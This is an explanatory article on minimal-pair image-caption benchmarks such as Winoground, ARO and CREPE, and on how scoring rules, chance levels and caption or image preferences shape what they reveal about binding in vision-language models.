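# Image-text minimal-pair datasets as tests of binding in vision-language models

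## What does a pair of captions with the same words test?

A vision-language model is an AI system that handles images and text together in tasks such as picking the photo that fits a sentence, writing a caption or answering questions about a picture. Since the late 2010s, researchers have tested these models with minimal pairs, which are two captions, two images or two image-caption pairs that differ in one controlled respect. The model has to tell the true match from the false one. In some of the best-known datasets, the two captions contain the same words. *Why is Winoground Hard?* (Diwan, Berry and colleagues, 2022) gives the example "there is a mug in some grass" and "there is some grass in a mug". The pair comes from *Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022), a hand-made set of 400 items, each with two captions and two photos.

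Suppose a model reduces each caption to a list of its words. Both captions yield the list "a, grass, in, is, mug, some, there". However the model compares that list with a photo, it gives both captions the same score and has to guess between them. A list of concepts has the same problem, because a mug lying on a lawn and a mug stuffed with grass both make a photo of a mug and some grass. Text researchers call a representation that keeps the words but discards their order a bag of words. Thrush and colleagues point out that a bag-of-words model could in theory do well on earlier tests of this kind, but not on Winoground.

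The list leaves out binding, which means representing which attribute belongs to which object, or which object fills which role in a relation. Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) test both kinds in *When and Why Vision-Language Models Behave Like Bags-of-Words*. For attribute binding, a model gets an image of a crouched cat near an open door and has to reject the caption "the open cat and the crouched door". For relation binding, it has to choose between "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse". The mug and grass captions also test relation binding, since they differ only in which thing is the container. The survey *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025) instead defines "multimodal binding" as linking words to the right regions of an image. A model might do that for "mug" and "grass" without representing which one is inside the other.

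Bag-of-words behaviour means matching on which words or concepts are present and ignoring how they combine. The term describes a model's behaviour rather than its design. The text half of CLIP, the most studied model in this literature, is a transformer that receives words in order and could in principle use that order, but Yuksekgonul and colleagues suspect that its training does little to encourage this. When they shuffled the words in the captions of two standard retrieval datasets, most models lost little accuracy in matching captions and photos among a thousand or more candidates. If the words alone are enough to find the photo, a model trained to find photos can ignore the grammar.

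Failing a pair does not prove that a model ignores how the words are arranged. Such a model would have to guess between the two captions, but a model may also guess because it missed a small or blurred object in the image, as Diwan and colleagues found likely for some Winoground items.

### How a model scores a caption

Each of these tests needs a number *s*(*I*, *C*) that measures how well caption *C* fits image *I*. Three kinds of model produce this number in different ways.

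A dual encoder has two separate networks. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) introduced CLIP, the standard example, in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. One network turns the image into a vector **u**, the other turns the caption into a vector **v**, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them:

*s*(*I*, *C*) = **u** · **v** / (‖**u**‖ ‖**v**‖)

CLIP learned from 400 million image-text pairs from the internet, in batches of 32,768. Training raised the cosine similarity between the image and caption vectors of each true pair in a batch and lowered it for every false combination. Few batches will have contained both a mug in grass and grass in a mug, so the words in a caption, regardless of their order, were usually enough to match it to its image. CLIP also encodes the image and caption separately and compares their vectors only at the final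 step, so any information about which object is inside the other must already be in each vector.

A fusion model lets the text and the image interact before it scores the pair. In BLIP (Li, Li and colleagues, 2022), cross-attention layers let the representation of each word draw on patches of the image. A final linear layer, the matching head, then classifies the pair as matched or unmatched, and its probability for "matched" serves as the score. Training favoured false pairs that the model's separate encoders rated as similar, which are harder to classify. Such a model could at least check "in" against the picture, but none of the early fusion models that Thrush and colleagues tested beat chance on Winoground's strictest measure.

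A generative model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, given an image. It can score a caption it did not write. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Role of Language Priors in Vision-Language Models*, multiply the probabilities that the model assigns to each token *t*ₖ of the caption, given the image and the tokens before it:

*P*(*C* | *I*) = ∏ₖ *P*(*t*ₖ | *t*₁, …, *t*ₖ₋₁, *I*)

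The model can evaluate all the tokens in one pass because the whole caption is given. But the resulting score also reflects how ordinary the sentence is. In one example, the photo shows people posing in a kitchen, but "people are cooking in a kitchen" is a slightly more likely sentence without the photo.

The alternative is to ask the model to choose. *What Do VLMs NOTICE?* (Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues, 2024) names two options in the prompt and, for one of its models, asks for a one-word answer. With commercial models, the method depends partly on which outputs the company makes available. *Test-Time Matching* (Zhu, Zhang and Tang, 2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to get probabilities, because GPT-5 did not return them at the time.

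BLIP can work in all three modes, so it can produce three different results on the same pair. Lin and colleagues found that its caption probabilities often matched images and captions better than the parts its developers had trained for matching. Some of that advantage came from datasets whose false captions are implausible as English. Still, a failed pair depends on both the model and the scoring method, so failure in one mode is not enough to conclude that BLIP can't bind.

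### Where the format comes from

Testing with pairs of nearly identical items is older than vision-language models. *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern, 2012) proposed a text-only test of this kind as an alternative to the Turing test. A typical item reads: "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big." The program must identify which object "it" refers to, and the answer is the trophy. Changing "big" to "small" makes the answer the suitcase. The examiner picks one version at random, so a program that always chooses the first noun gets half the items right.

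More generally, Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) explain in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* that any clue that doesn't depend on the changed word favors the same answer in both versions, so it is wrong in one of them. A program can still use clues that come from the changed word. Levesque and colleagues warned against items such as "The racecar zoomed by the school bus because it was going so fast", which a program can solve just by knowing that "racecar" and "fast" tend to occur together.

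The three people who proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge expected that a carefully written set of schemas would require thinking to solve. At a contest in 2016, no system did much better than chance, but by November 2019 one had reached 90.1% on the standard set of 273 sentences. Kocijan and colleagues, who include two of the proposers, concluded that solving the schemas is not enough to show commonsense reasoning. A high score on a caption test may likewise not be enough to show binding.

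Early image-text datasets changed a word or a picture. In *FOIL it! Find One mismatch between Image and Language caption*, Shekhar, Pezzelle and colleagues (2017) started from MS-COCO, a large collection of everyday photos with human-written captions, and replaced one noun in a caption with a similar but wrong one, such as "motorcycle" for "bicycle". They replaced a noun only if more than one of the photo's captions used it, so the object was probably prominent. The wrong noun could not name anything that MS-COCO's annotators had marked in the photo. Of the false captions that remained for each photo, they kept the one to which a captioning program gave the highest probability.

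FOIL-COCO has 297,268 items. A model has to classify each caption as right or wrong, find the wrong word and correct it. In the classification task, the majority vote of three people was right 92.89% of the time, while models at the time did poorly. Shekhar and colleagues argued that a model could not solve the dataset from language cues alone, though later work found a language bias in its captions.

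*Probing Image-Language Transformers for Verb Understanding* (Hendricks and Nematzadeh, 2021) tests models by keeping the sentence the same and changing the photo. Its dataset, SVO-Probes, describes each scene by a subject, a verb and an object. Each sentence comes with a photo that matches it and another in which one of these elements differs. For a sentence about a girl lying on grass, the second photo might show a puppy lying on the grass, a girl sitting, or a girl lying on a beach. The dataset covers 421 verbs and has more than 48,000 image-sentence pairs. Every model tested did worst when the verb differed.

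They also counted any output of 0.5 or more as a "match" instead of ranking the two photos against each other. A fusion model that gives 0.91 to the right photo and 0.90 to the wrong one would pass a ranking test even though it accepted a false match. With the 0.5 threshold, their main model's average accuracy was 64.3%. On FOIL-COCO, the same model accepted 99.0% of the true captions but rejected only 11.8% of the false ones, which shows why the choice matters.

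However, neither dataset requires binding. A model can reject the "motorcycle" caption by detecting that the photo has no motorcycle, and it can reject the sitting girl by recognising the posture. A model that recognised things well and treated the caption as a list of words could pass both tests. Replacing an element tests whether a model recognises that element, whereas swapping two elements keeps the same things in the scene and changes only who does what or which thing has which property. Thrush and colleagues took the twin format from the Winograd schemas, added a photo for each caption, and used the same words in both captions.

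### A score and a testbed

Most papers use these datasets to score models. Winoground's strictest measure counts an item as correct only if the model gets every comparison in it right, and random guessing would score 16.67%. In 2022, one version of CLIP scored 8.00%, against 85.50% for crowd workers. By 2025, GPT-4.1 scored 69.75% in tests by Zhu and colleagues, and 91.38% under a more lenient rule that only requires the correct pairing to have the higher total. These scores measure how often a model sorts the items correctly under a given rule, but not how it does so, and two models with the same score may work quite differently.

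Other researchers use the pairs as controlled inputs for studying what happens inside a model. They run the model on both members of a pair and compare its internal states. If the inputs differ in only one respect, any difference in the states must come from that respect. This use requires each pair to be more closely matched than scoring does. An accidental difference in the background may average out over the thousands of items behind a score, but a researcher comparing internal states may end up tracing that difference instead of the intended one. Golovanevsky and colleagues, who took their image pairs from SVO-Probes and two other collections, accept that backgrounds vary between the paired photos, but argue that the models' image encoders are robust enough for this not to matter.

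Such work usually aims to support a mechanistic claim, meaning a claim about which component of the model computes the answer and how. "CLIP ignores word order", by contrast, is a claim about behaviour. As an example of a mechanistic claim, Golovanevsky and colleagues report that particular cross-attention heads in BLIP (small units that carry information from the image to the text) detect objects, while others suppress objects or outliers. In LLaVA, a generative model that processes image and text in a single stream, they found only heads that suppress outliers.

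Most of the evidence for claims about a model's internals comes from two methods. The first, probing, has a confusing name, because Thrush and colleagues also call Winoground a "probing" dataset, meaning a specialised test that does not examine the model's internals.

A probe, in the narrower sense, is a small classifier trained on a model's internal vectors to find out what information they contain, whether or not the model uses it. Diwan and colleagues used 300 Winoground items to train probes to pick the right match from the vectors of two fusion models. On the other 100 items, the probes were right between 48.5% and 59.5% of the time, hardly better than control probes for which the labels of a random half of the items had been flipped.

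Activation patching copies an internal state from a model's run on one input into its run on a contrasting input, to see whether the output changes. If the model is processing a photo of a goat, and copying in one layer's state from its run on a photo of a puppy makes it more likely to answer "puppy", then the answer depends on something in that state.

Replacing the puppy with the goat changes which things are in the picture, so the components that patching identifies may only recognize objects. To look for binding, a researcher needs two inputs that contain the same things with their places swapped, like the mug and the grass.

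## How were the main datasets built?

Few of the datasets consist entirely of pairs like the mug and the grass. Most started from photos and true captions that other researchers had collected, and a program altered each caption slightly to produce a false one, known as a hard negative. *SUGARCREPE* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) sorts hard negatives by the kind of change. A program can alter the caption "yellow vase on top of television" by replacing an element ("red vase on top of television"), swapping two ("yellow television on top of vase"), adding one ("yellow vase and lamp on top of television") or shuffling the words ("top vase television yellow of on").

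Of the four types of edit, only swaps test binding directly. A model can reject the red vase or the added lamp just by detecting that the photo doesn't contain one, as with FOIL-COCO's motorcycle. Shuffling keeps the same words, but the result is usually not grammatical English, and a model might reject it for that reason alone.

Replacing a spatial word with its opposite is the closest thing to an exception. If a cat is on a table, the table is also under the cat, so both words fit the scene, and a model that understood them would need to know which object each one applies to. But the two captions still contain different words, so a model can prefer the true one because "on" is the usual word in captions of such photos.

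### Datasets that mostly replace words

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) built *VL-CheckList* to find out which abilities a model lacks, because an average score on a task such as answering questions about photos doesn't reveal this. They used four annotated collections, relying most on Visual Genome, a set of more than 100,000 photos in which people marked the objects, their attributes and the relations between them. Of the other three, SWiG labels who or what plays each role in an action, HAKE describes human activities down to what each body part is doing, and VAW covers attributes.

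The method can change "a black bear is holding a stick" by replacing "black" with "red", "a stick" with "an apple", or "holding" with "throwing". For Visual Genome captions, a program picked the new word at random, subject to a cutoff on its similarity to the old one. New attributes came from the same class as the old ones, so a color replaced a color. The researchers corrected some unsuitable pairs by hand. They then divided the attribute items into color, material, size, state and action, and the relation items into spatial relations and actions. They also sorted items by how large the object was and how close to the center of the photo.

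In *A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar*, Udandarao, Cherti and colleagues (2025) count 46,833 items in VL-CheckList. *Incorporating Structured Representations into Pretrained Vision & Language Models Using Scene Graphs* (2023) reports results without the Visual Genome items, so two scores labeled "VL-CheckList" may not be comparable.

An earlier dataset started from grammar and meaning instead of from types of visual content. Parcalabescu, Cafagna and colleagues (2021), in *VALSE*, chose six linguistic phenomena and wrote a rule for falsifying each:

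- **Existence:** "There are no animals shown" becomes "There are animals shown".
- **Plurality:** "some flowers" becomes "exactly one flower".
- **Counting:** four zebras become six.
- **Spatial relations:** a cat plays with a pocket knife underneath a table instead of on it.
- **Actions:** a program changes the verb, or exchanges the participants.
- **Coreference:** after "Buffalos walk along grass. Are they in a zoo?", the answer changes from "No" to "Yes".

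They put more work into checking the false captions than most of their successors did. They kept word frequencies similar in true and false captions, and used language models to suggest plausible new verbs and prepositions. Three people then reviewed each item without knowing which caption was the original, and the item stayed in only if at least two of them judged that the true caption, and not the false one, described the photo. This left 87.7% of the candidates, or about 6,800 items.

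Most of VALSE does not test binding. Some items, for instance, require a model to count zebras but not to work out which zebra has which property. The exception is a 949-item test in which a program used SWiG's role labels to swap the participants, turning "a man shouts at a woman" into "a woman shouts at a man".

### Swaps from scene graphs

To make swaps in bulk, a program needs a record of which attribute goes with which object. A scene graph stores this as a network that links objects to their attributes and to each other. Yuksekgonul and colleagues used scene graphs of Visual Genome photos to build the two main parts of their dataset, ARO (Attribution, Relation and Order).

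Yuksekgonul and colleagues first discarded every object that took up less than a quarter of the photo's width or height, since a model might fail to recognize it. From the remaining objects, they chose pairs from different categories for the relation test, and pairs in which both the objects and their attributes differed for the attribution test. They cropped the photo to the smallest box that contained both objects and filled in a template, such as "the [object 1] is [relation] [object 2]". They then swapped the objects or the attributes to make the false caption. They dropped symmetric relations such as "near" and "next to", because those captions stay true after a swap.

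This produced 23,937 relation items covering 48 relations, and 28,748 attribution items covering 117 pairs of attributes. "To the left of" and "to the right of" account for 7,741 items each, together almost two-thirds of the relation test, while some verbs have about ten.

Ma, Hong and colleagues (2022) also used Visual Genome to build *CREPE*, but they asked two other questions. The first was whether models show systematicity, the ability to understand familiar elements in unfamiliar combinations. For example, a model may have seen many pink things and many cars in training, but never a pink car. Ma and colleagues ran a parser over the captions of three large training sets and listed the single elements (objects, attributes and relations) and the combinations in each. This let them separate test captions whose combinations had all occurred in training from those with at least one new combination.

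Some of the false captions in this part replace one element. Others split a combination in two, so that "a pink car" becomes "a blue car and a pink toy". Ma and colleagues intended the second type to test binding, and the photo contains pink and a car. But the false caption also mentions blue and a toy, so a model can reject it by checking whether the photo contains them.

The second question is about productivity, which means whether a model can still match a caption to its image as the caption gets more complex. A program took a random walk through a scene graph to collect 4 to 12 elements. A template turned the smallest sets into captions, and the language model GPT-3 wrote the longer captions. The program made false versions of each caption by replacing an element, swapping elements or inserting a negation ("There is no yellow vase on top of television"). Only 33,260 of the 183,855 false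 captions are swaps.

Many of those swapped captions may be true of the image. When people checked a sample, they judged only about 70% of the swapped and negated captions to be false. Scene graphs leave things out, so a program that relies on them can't always check whether a new caption is true.

### Pairs written by hand

Winoground avoided this problem by using people instead of a program. Thrush and colleagues gave four experts in vision-language research and computational linguistics access to the photo agency Getty Images, and asked them to write captions and find photos together, as creatively as they could. The two captions in each item had to contain the same words, or at least the same meaningful parts of words, in a different order, and the annotator had to prefer the correct pairings of captions and photos over the crossed ones.

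The experts labelled the swaps with 70 linguistic tags, which fall into three groups. In 141 items the swap moves objects, as in "a lightbulb surrounding some plants" and "some plants surrounding a lightbulb". In 233 it moves words that describe or relate objects, such as the adjectives in "the taller person hugs the shorter person". In the remaining 26 it moves both, and some of these swaps change what the words mean. "It's a fire truck" becomes "it's a truck fire", and "watching the present" becomes "presenting the watch". A model could solve the fire truck item by recognizing a burning truck, so an item doesn't necessarily test binding just because its two captions use the same words.

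Winoground is also unusual in having a photo for each caption. In ten of the 17 datasets that Udandarao and colleagues surveyed, a model only chooses a caption for an image. In two it only chooses an image for a caption, and in five it does both. The first ten include VL-CheckList, VALSE, ARO and CREPE. They also include SugarCrepe, by Hsieh and colleagues, for which ChatGPT wrote the false captions.

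| Dataset | Size | Image source | Type of negative | Images per item | What varies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winoground | 400 items | Getty Images | Swap, by hand | Two | Objects, relations or both |
| VL-CheckList | 46,833 items | Visual Genome, SWiG, HAKE, VAW | Replace | One | An object, attribute or relation |
| VALSE | About 6,800 items | MS-COCO, SWiG | Mostly replace; 949 swaps | One | Six linguistic phenomena |
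| ARO, relations | 23,937 items | Visual Genome | Swap | One | Which object fills which role |
| ARO, attribution | 28,748 items | Visual Genome | Swap | One | Which object has which attribute |
| ARO, word order | About 6,000 items | MS-COCO, Flickr30k | Shuffle, in four ways | One | Word order |
| CREPE, systematicity | Over 300,000 false captions for each of three training sets | Visual Genome | Replace, or replace and add | One | Elements, in familiar and new combinations |
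| CREPE, productivity | 183,855 false captions | Visual Genome | Replace, negate; 33,260 swaps | One | Elements, at nine levels of complexity |
| SugarCrepe | 7,512 items | MS-COCO | Replace, add; 912 swaps | One | An object, attribute or relation |

### What the first tests found

The first results are for models from 2022 or earlier. On VL-CheckList, where guessing gives 50%, the seven models that Zhao and colleagues tested scored 78% to 86% when the false caption named a wrong object, 61% to 80% on attributes, and 58% to 69% on relations. CLIP got 82.8% on objects but only 49.1% on spatial relations, which is about chance. Its object score also fell from 88.8% for large objects to 75.7% for small ones, so even these simple items partly measure how well a model recognizes small objects.

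Results on VALSE were similar. The best model overall, a version of ViLBERT trained on 12 tasks at once, chose the right caption 95.6% of the time on the existence test but only 58.9% of the time when the false caption swapped the participants in an action. CLIP did best of the five models on those swaps, with 68.6%. The language model GPT-2 reached 76.9% from the captions alone, so CLIP's score is at best weak evidence of binding.

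In ARO's attribution test, CLIP scored 62%, Flava 73%, X-VLM 87% and BLIP 88%. (Flava and X-VLM are other vision-language models of the period.) On relations, CLIP and BLIP both scored about 60% and X-VLM 73%. BLIP was good at deciding whether the cat or the door was open, but much worse at deciding which object was acting on the other. It gave "the grass is eating the horse" a probability of 81%. The relation averages count every relation equally, so they barely reflect the results for left and right, where all four models scored between 49% and 52%.

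Flava's score of only 25% on relations is harder to explain, because a bag-of-words model would score about 50%. Flava chose the true caption in just 12% of the 1,684 items with the relation "on". Word order must have affected its choices, but it consistently chose the wrong order. Yuksekgonul and colleagues rightly count this as a failure of compositional understanding, but it isn't bag-of-words behaviour.

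CREPE provides some evidence that swapped captions test something other than object recognition. Ma and colleagues compared each model's scores with its accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of naming the object in a photo. ImageNet accuracy accounted for between 55% and 79% of the variation between models on captions with a replaced element, depending on the caption's complexity. On swapped captions, it accounted for 7% and 8% at the lower two complexities they examined and 47% at the highest. Models that were better at naming objects were thus better at catching replaced words, but often no better at catching swaps. The comparison is weakened by three problems: many of the swapped captions may be true, the simplest set contains only 135 captions, and scores on longer captions were near or below chance, which leaves little real difference between models to explain.

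Models also did worse on combinations they had not seen in training. When a false caption replaced one element, models trained on LAION-400M, the largest of the three training sets, found the true caption less often if it contained such a combination. The drop was more than 10 percentage points and reached 12.5 for one version of CLIP. Models trained on the two smaller sets lost 3 to 5 points, but they started from lower scores.

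Besides its strictest measure, the group score, Winoground reports a text score (the right caption for both photos) and an image score (the right photo for both captions). Guessing gives 25% on each of these two. The best models reached 38% on text and 20.5% on images, while crowd workers reached 89.5% and 88.5%. The best group score for a model was 14.5%, compared with 16.67% expected from guessing and 85.5% for crowd workers. With only 400 items, the 95% confidence interval for the best model's group score runs from about 7% to 22%, so the result is compatible with chance but still far below the crowd workers' score.

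If anything, the human figures are too low, because the crowd workers saw one photo and one caption at a time and said whether they matched, whereas the experts could compare all four combinations. For example, the caption "the kid with the magnifying glass looks at them" was meant for the photo in which the child isn't looking through the magnifying glass. All ten workers accepted it for both photos, since the child is holding a magnifying glass in each.

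### Shuffled captions and the shortcut argument

The third part of ARO tests whether models are sensitive to word order in general. Yuksekgonul and colleagues took captions from MS-COCO and Flickr30k, which they also used to test retrieval (matching captions and photos), and shuffled each caption in four ways. The first rearranges only the nouns and adjectives, so that "remarkable scene with a blue ball behind a green chair" becomes "green ball with a remarkable chair behind a blue scene". The second rearranges all the other words. The third and fourth divide the caption into groups of three words. The third then shuffles the groups, and the fourth shuffles the words within each group.

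The model had to pick the original from the five versions, so random guessing would be right 20% of the time. CLIP scored 46% on MS-COCO and 59.5% on Flickr30k, BLIP scored 32% and 37%, and Flava scored 4% and 13%. Yuksekgonul and colleagues conclude that models have little or no preference for correctly formed sentences. That conclusion seems too strong for CLIP, which did more than twice as well as chance, but CLIP's scores are still poor given that most of the alternatives are gibberish.

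The researchers ran their retrieval test with shuffled captions to find out why nobody had noticed this in ordinary retrieval tests, where the same models did well. The table shows how often the top-ranked caption for an MS-COCO photo was correct.

| Change to the captions | CLIP | BLIP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 81.4% |
| Nouns and adjectives shuffled | 42.0% | 71.0% |
| All other words shuffled | 41.5% | 76.7% |
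| All words shuffled | 34.1% | 69.0% |

Yuksekgonul and colleagues describe the losses as marginal. That is roughly fair for BLIP, especially on Flickr30k, where its score fell from 97.2% to 90.2% when all the words were shuffled. CLIP lost about a third of its correct answers on MS-COCO, but it still found a correct caption for a third of the photos among the shuffled captions of 5,000 images.

The two partial shuffles help show where the losses come from. Shuffling the nouns and adjectives destroys the information about what goes with what, while shuffling the other words leaves the nouns and adjectives in their original order. Both shuffles lowered CLIP's performance by about the same amount, so some of its loss probably comes from the text being strange rather than from missing binding information. Shuffling the nouns and adjectives lowered BLIP's performance more than twice as much as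 shuffling the other words.

The researchers also take these results as evidence about training. CLIP's contrastive training is itself a form of retrieval, so they argue that it rewards ignoring word order as a shortcut.

The experiment only partly supports this argument. It shows that word order is unnecessary for most matches in two test sets, but the remaining losses suggest that order helps with some of them, so training may still reward a model a little for using it. The experiment also didn't change how any model was trained. Yuksekgonul and colleagues didn't have the computing power to train a model from scratch, so they fine-tuned CLIP on batches that included swapped captions to produce NegCLIP.

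## How is a pair scored, and what would a model that never sees the image get?

In SugarCrepe and in ARO's relation and attribution tests, a model gets an image *I*, a true caption *C* and a false caption *C*′. It gets the item right if

*s*(*I*, *C*) > *s*(*I*, *C*′)

Two-caption accuracy is the percentage of items it gets right, and guessing gives 50%.

A Winoground item has two images and two captions, so a model produces four scores. *I*₀ belongs with *C*₀, and *I*₁ with *C*₁. The model passes the text score if it picks the right caption for both images:

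*s*(*I*₀, *C*₀) > *s*(*I*₀, *C*₁) and *s*(*I*₁, *C*₁) > *s*(*I*₁, *C*₀)

It passes the image score if it picks the right image for both captions:

*s*(*I*₀, *C*₀) > *s*(*I*₁, *C*₀) and *s*(*I*₁, *C*₁) > *s*(*I*₀, *C*₁)

It passes the group score if it gets all four comparisons right.

To find the chance levels, suppose a model produces four random numbers. The text score involves two comparisons between separate pairs of numbers, so the model passes ½ × ½ = 25% of the time. The image score has the same chance level. To pass the group score, both matching scores have to be higher than both mismatched ones. Four of the 24 possible rankings meet this condition, because the top two scores can come in either order and so can the bottom two. The chance level for the group score is therefore 4/24, or 16.67%.

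A model that guesses at random gets a group score of about 16.7%. It passes the text score 25% of the time, and when it does, it also passes the image score two-thirds of the time, because both scores use the same four numbers. *Inference-Time Structural Reasoning for Compositional Vision-Language Understanding* (Bhattacharya, 2026) instead multiplies 25% by 25% and puts chance at 6.3%. That makes CLIP's group score of 9.0% look slightly better than guessing, when it is well below.

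### Separating preferences from matching

A group score of 9% could come from a model that has no idea which caption goes with which image. It could also come from a model that usually knows but strongly favours one of the two images. To tell these apart, it helps to split the four scores into parts. Any two-by-two table of numbers is the sum of an overall mean *m*, a caption preference *a*, an image preference *b* and an interaction term *g*:

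| | Caption *C*₀ | Caption *C*₁ |
|---|---|---|
| Image *I*₀ | *m* + *a*₀ + *b*₀ + *g* | *m* + *a*₁ + *b*₀ − *g* |
| Image *I*₁ | *m* + *a*₀ + *b*₁ − *g* | *m* + *a*₁ + *b*₁ + *g* |

The caption preference is the part of the score that favours one caption whatever the image, and the image preference favours one image whatever the caption. The two *a*'s add up to zero, and so do the two *b*'s. Only *g* depends on which caption goes with which image, which also makes it a useful quantity to track in activation patching. It is a quarter of the difference between the matching and mismatched totals:

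*g* = [*s*(*I*₀, *C*₀) + *s*(*I*₁, *C*₁) − *s*(*I*₀, *C*₁) − *s*(*I*₁, *C*₀)] / 4

For image *I*₀, the right caption beats the wrong one by (*a*₀ − *a*₁) + 2*g*. For *I*₁, it does so by (*a*₁ − *a*₀) + 2*g*. A caption preference thus helps with one image exactly as much as it hurts with the other, and both differences are positive only if 2*g* is larger than the gap between the *a*'s. The same subtraction down the columns gives the condition for the image score:

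- Text score: 2*g* > |*a*₀ − *a*₁|
- Image score: 2*g* > |*b*₀ − *b*₁|
- Group score: 2*g* is larger than both gaps

Suppose *I*₀ and *C*₀ are the mug in some grass, *I*₁ and *C*₁ are the grass in a mug, and a model gives these scores:

| | "a mug in some grass" | "some grass in a mug" |
|---|---|---|
| Photo of a mug in grass | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Photo of grass in a mug | 0.26 | 0.30 |

The model picks the second caption for both photos, so it fails the text score. It picks the first photo for both captions, so it fails the image score, and therefore the group score too. But the scores of the matching pairs add up to 0.61 and those of the mismatched pairs to 0.59, so the best overall matching is the correct one. 2*g* is 0.01 (*g* = 0.005), while the gap between the caption preferences is 0.03 and between the image preferences 0.04.

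A blind model, which receives only the captions, gives each caption the same score for both images. Its *g* is always zero, so it fails all three measures on every item. If a coin flip decided ties, it would pass the image score a quarter of the time, but it would still fail the text and group scores because it scores the same caption higher for both images. A bag-of-words model also has a *g* of zero on the mug and grass example.

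Items with only one image lack this protection. The difference between the two captions' scores is still (*a*₀ − *a*₁) + 2*g*, but one image isn't enough to tell how much comes from each term. A blind model gets 100% if it always scores the true caption's wording higher, and blind models do score well on several of these datasets. A bias toward certain wording can also lower a model's score. Flava's 25% on ARO's relation test could come from pairing objects with the wrong roles, or just from scoring the wording of the false captions higher.

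### Why models score below chance

The one in six also follows from the three conditions. If the four scores are random, the caption gap, the image gap and 2*g* (ignoring its sign) are equally likely to be the largest of the three. So 2*g* is the largest a third of the time, and it is positive in half of those cases. The chance score of 16.67% therefore depends on the two gaps tending to be no larger than 2*g*. If a model's gaps are larger, it can score below chance even though *g* is usually positive.

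Anudeep and Poddar (2026), in *Where Compositionality Hides*, split the scores in an equivalent way and found that *g* was positive in 64.5% of Winoground items for CLIP ViT-B/32, the version used in most of these comparisons. Only 31% of items passed the text score, 11.25% the image score and 9% the group score. Of the 355 items that failed the image score, 213 (60%) had a positive *g* that was too small to overcome the image preference. For the other four dual encoders they tested, the share was 60% to 64%.

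They also found a way to remove most of the image preference without retraining. They average the vectors of the item's two captions, then remove the part of each image vector that points in the direction of this average. That part adds the same amount to an image's score with either caption, so removing it can't change which caption the model picks. It does change the comparisons between images, and they prove that the group score then always equals the original text score. For CLIP ViT-B/32, the group score rose from 9% to 31%. In the other 69% of items, the model picks the wrong caption for at least one image, which no correction of this kind can fix.

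Thrush and colleagues noticed that every model they tested had a lower image score than text score, and left the reason open. A larger image preference would explain it, and results from a dataset with more similar images give some support for this. In *CompoSET*, Delisle and Perona (2026) generated pairs of images that differ by a single edit, such as the colour of one object. All 22 dual encoders they tested on these pairs had a higher image score than text score.

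Caption preferences can be just as damaging. Delisle and Perona also tested CLIP ViT-B/32 on What's Up, a dataset of photos that show two objects in different positions. When CLIP had to choose between "left of" and "right of", it was correct on 90.7% of the photos where the answer was "left of" and 11.2% of those where it was "right of". Its average of about 51% looks like guessing, but CLIP mostly picked "left of". Its group score for left and right was 0%.

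A very low group score is therefore weak evidence that a model prefers the wrong assignment. When a CompoSET edit swaps the colours of two objects, 21 of the 22 dual encoders get a group score of 5.8% or less. Delisle and Perona conclude that the encoders systematically prefer the wrong assignment, but this doesn't follow from the scores, because a model with large preferences can score 0% even if *g* is positive in every item. The conclusion would require *g* to be negative in well over half of the items.

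The split also helps explain a failed attempt to improve CLIP and BLIP. Bhattacharya added to each score a number meant to capture who does what to whom, but calculated it from the two captions alone. Neither model's text, image or group score changed. Bhattacharya suggests that the added signal was too weak, but without the image, even a strong signal would have changed only the caption preference and not *g*.

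### Preferences in generative models

When a generative model scores a caption by its probability, the score depends partly on the image for reasons unrelated to how well the two match, so the method can favor one image over the other. With this method, Qwen2-VL had a text score of 36.5% but an image score of 0.5% on 200 CompoSET items. Delisle and Perona therefore treat the text score as the main result for such models.

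Models choosing between two options often favour one because of its position in the prompt. When Gemini 2.5 Flash had to choose the right CompoSET image for a caption, it was correct 76.5% of the time if the right image came first and 30.0% if it came second. Claude Haiku 4.5 leaned towards the second option. If a tester always put the right answer first, a model that always chose the first option would get a perfect score.

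Delisle and Perona asked every question twice, reversing the order the second time, and averaged the results, so a model with only a position preference would be right half the time. For Gemini, the two figures average to about 53%, barely better than guessing. With this correction, the group scores on the 200 items were 42.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 13.0% for Haiku and 12.0% for Gemini.

Asking about one image and one caption at a time avoids the problem. The model answers whether the caption fits the image, and its probability of "yes" is the score. A tendency to say "yes" to everything mostly raises all four scores together, so it has little effect on the comparisons.

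### Scoring the matching as a whole

Zhu and colleagues argue that the group score underestimates models. Their more lenient measure, GroupMatch, only requires the correct matching to have the highest total score. With two images and two captions, an item passes if

*s*(*I*₀, *C*₀) + *s*(*I*₁, *C*₁) > *s*(*I*₀, *C*₁) + *s*(*I*₁, *C*₀)

This is the same as asking whether *g* is positive. The preferences cancel out, so the mug and grass example passes. Chance is 50%. (With *k* images and *k* captions, it is 1/*k*!, compared with (*k* − 1)!/(2*k* − 1)! for the group score. For three of each, that is one in 6 against one in 60.)

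Extra training can turn a success on GroupMatch into a success on the ordinary group score. For each test item, Zhu and colleagues take the matching with the higher total and train the model on it until both chosen pairs outscore both rejected ones. This requires no answer key, but it can raise the group score without making the model better. Scoring the chosen pairs 1 and the others 0 would have the same effect, and the procedure raises a random guesser's group score from 16.67% to 50%. Because the extra training can always convert GroupMatch successes into group-score successes, Zhu and colleagues report the GroupMatch results directly.

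They then go a step further with Test-Time Matching, in which a model trains itself on the test items over several rounds:

1. The model picks a matching for every item.
2. The researchers keep only the matchings that win by a large margin, usually 15% to 30% of the items at first.
3. They train the model on those matchings as if they were correct.
4. They lower the required margin and repeat, usually for ten rounds, until the training covers over 90% of the items.

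The order matters because the matchings with the largest margins are more often right. When the researchers started with a low margin and raised it instead, SigLIP-B16, a dual encoder similar to CLIP, didn't improve at all. These are their Winoground results:

| Model | Group score | GroupMatch | After Test-Time Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 16.67% | 50% | – |
| CLIP-B16 | 7.25% | 60.00% | 65.44% |
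| SigLIP-B16 | 10.25% | 67.00% | 72.50% |
| SigLIP-L16 | 13.00% | 69.50% | 72.75% |
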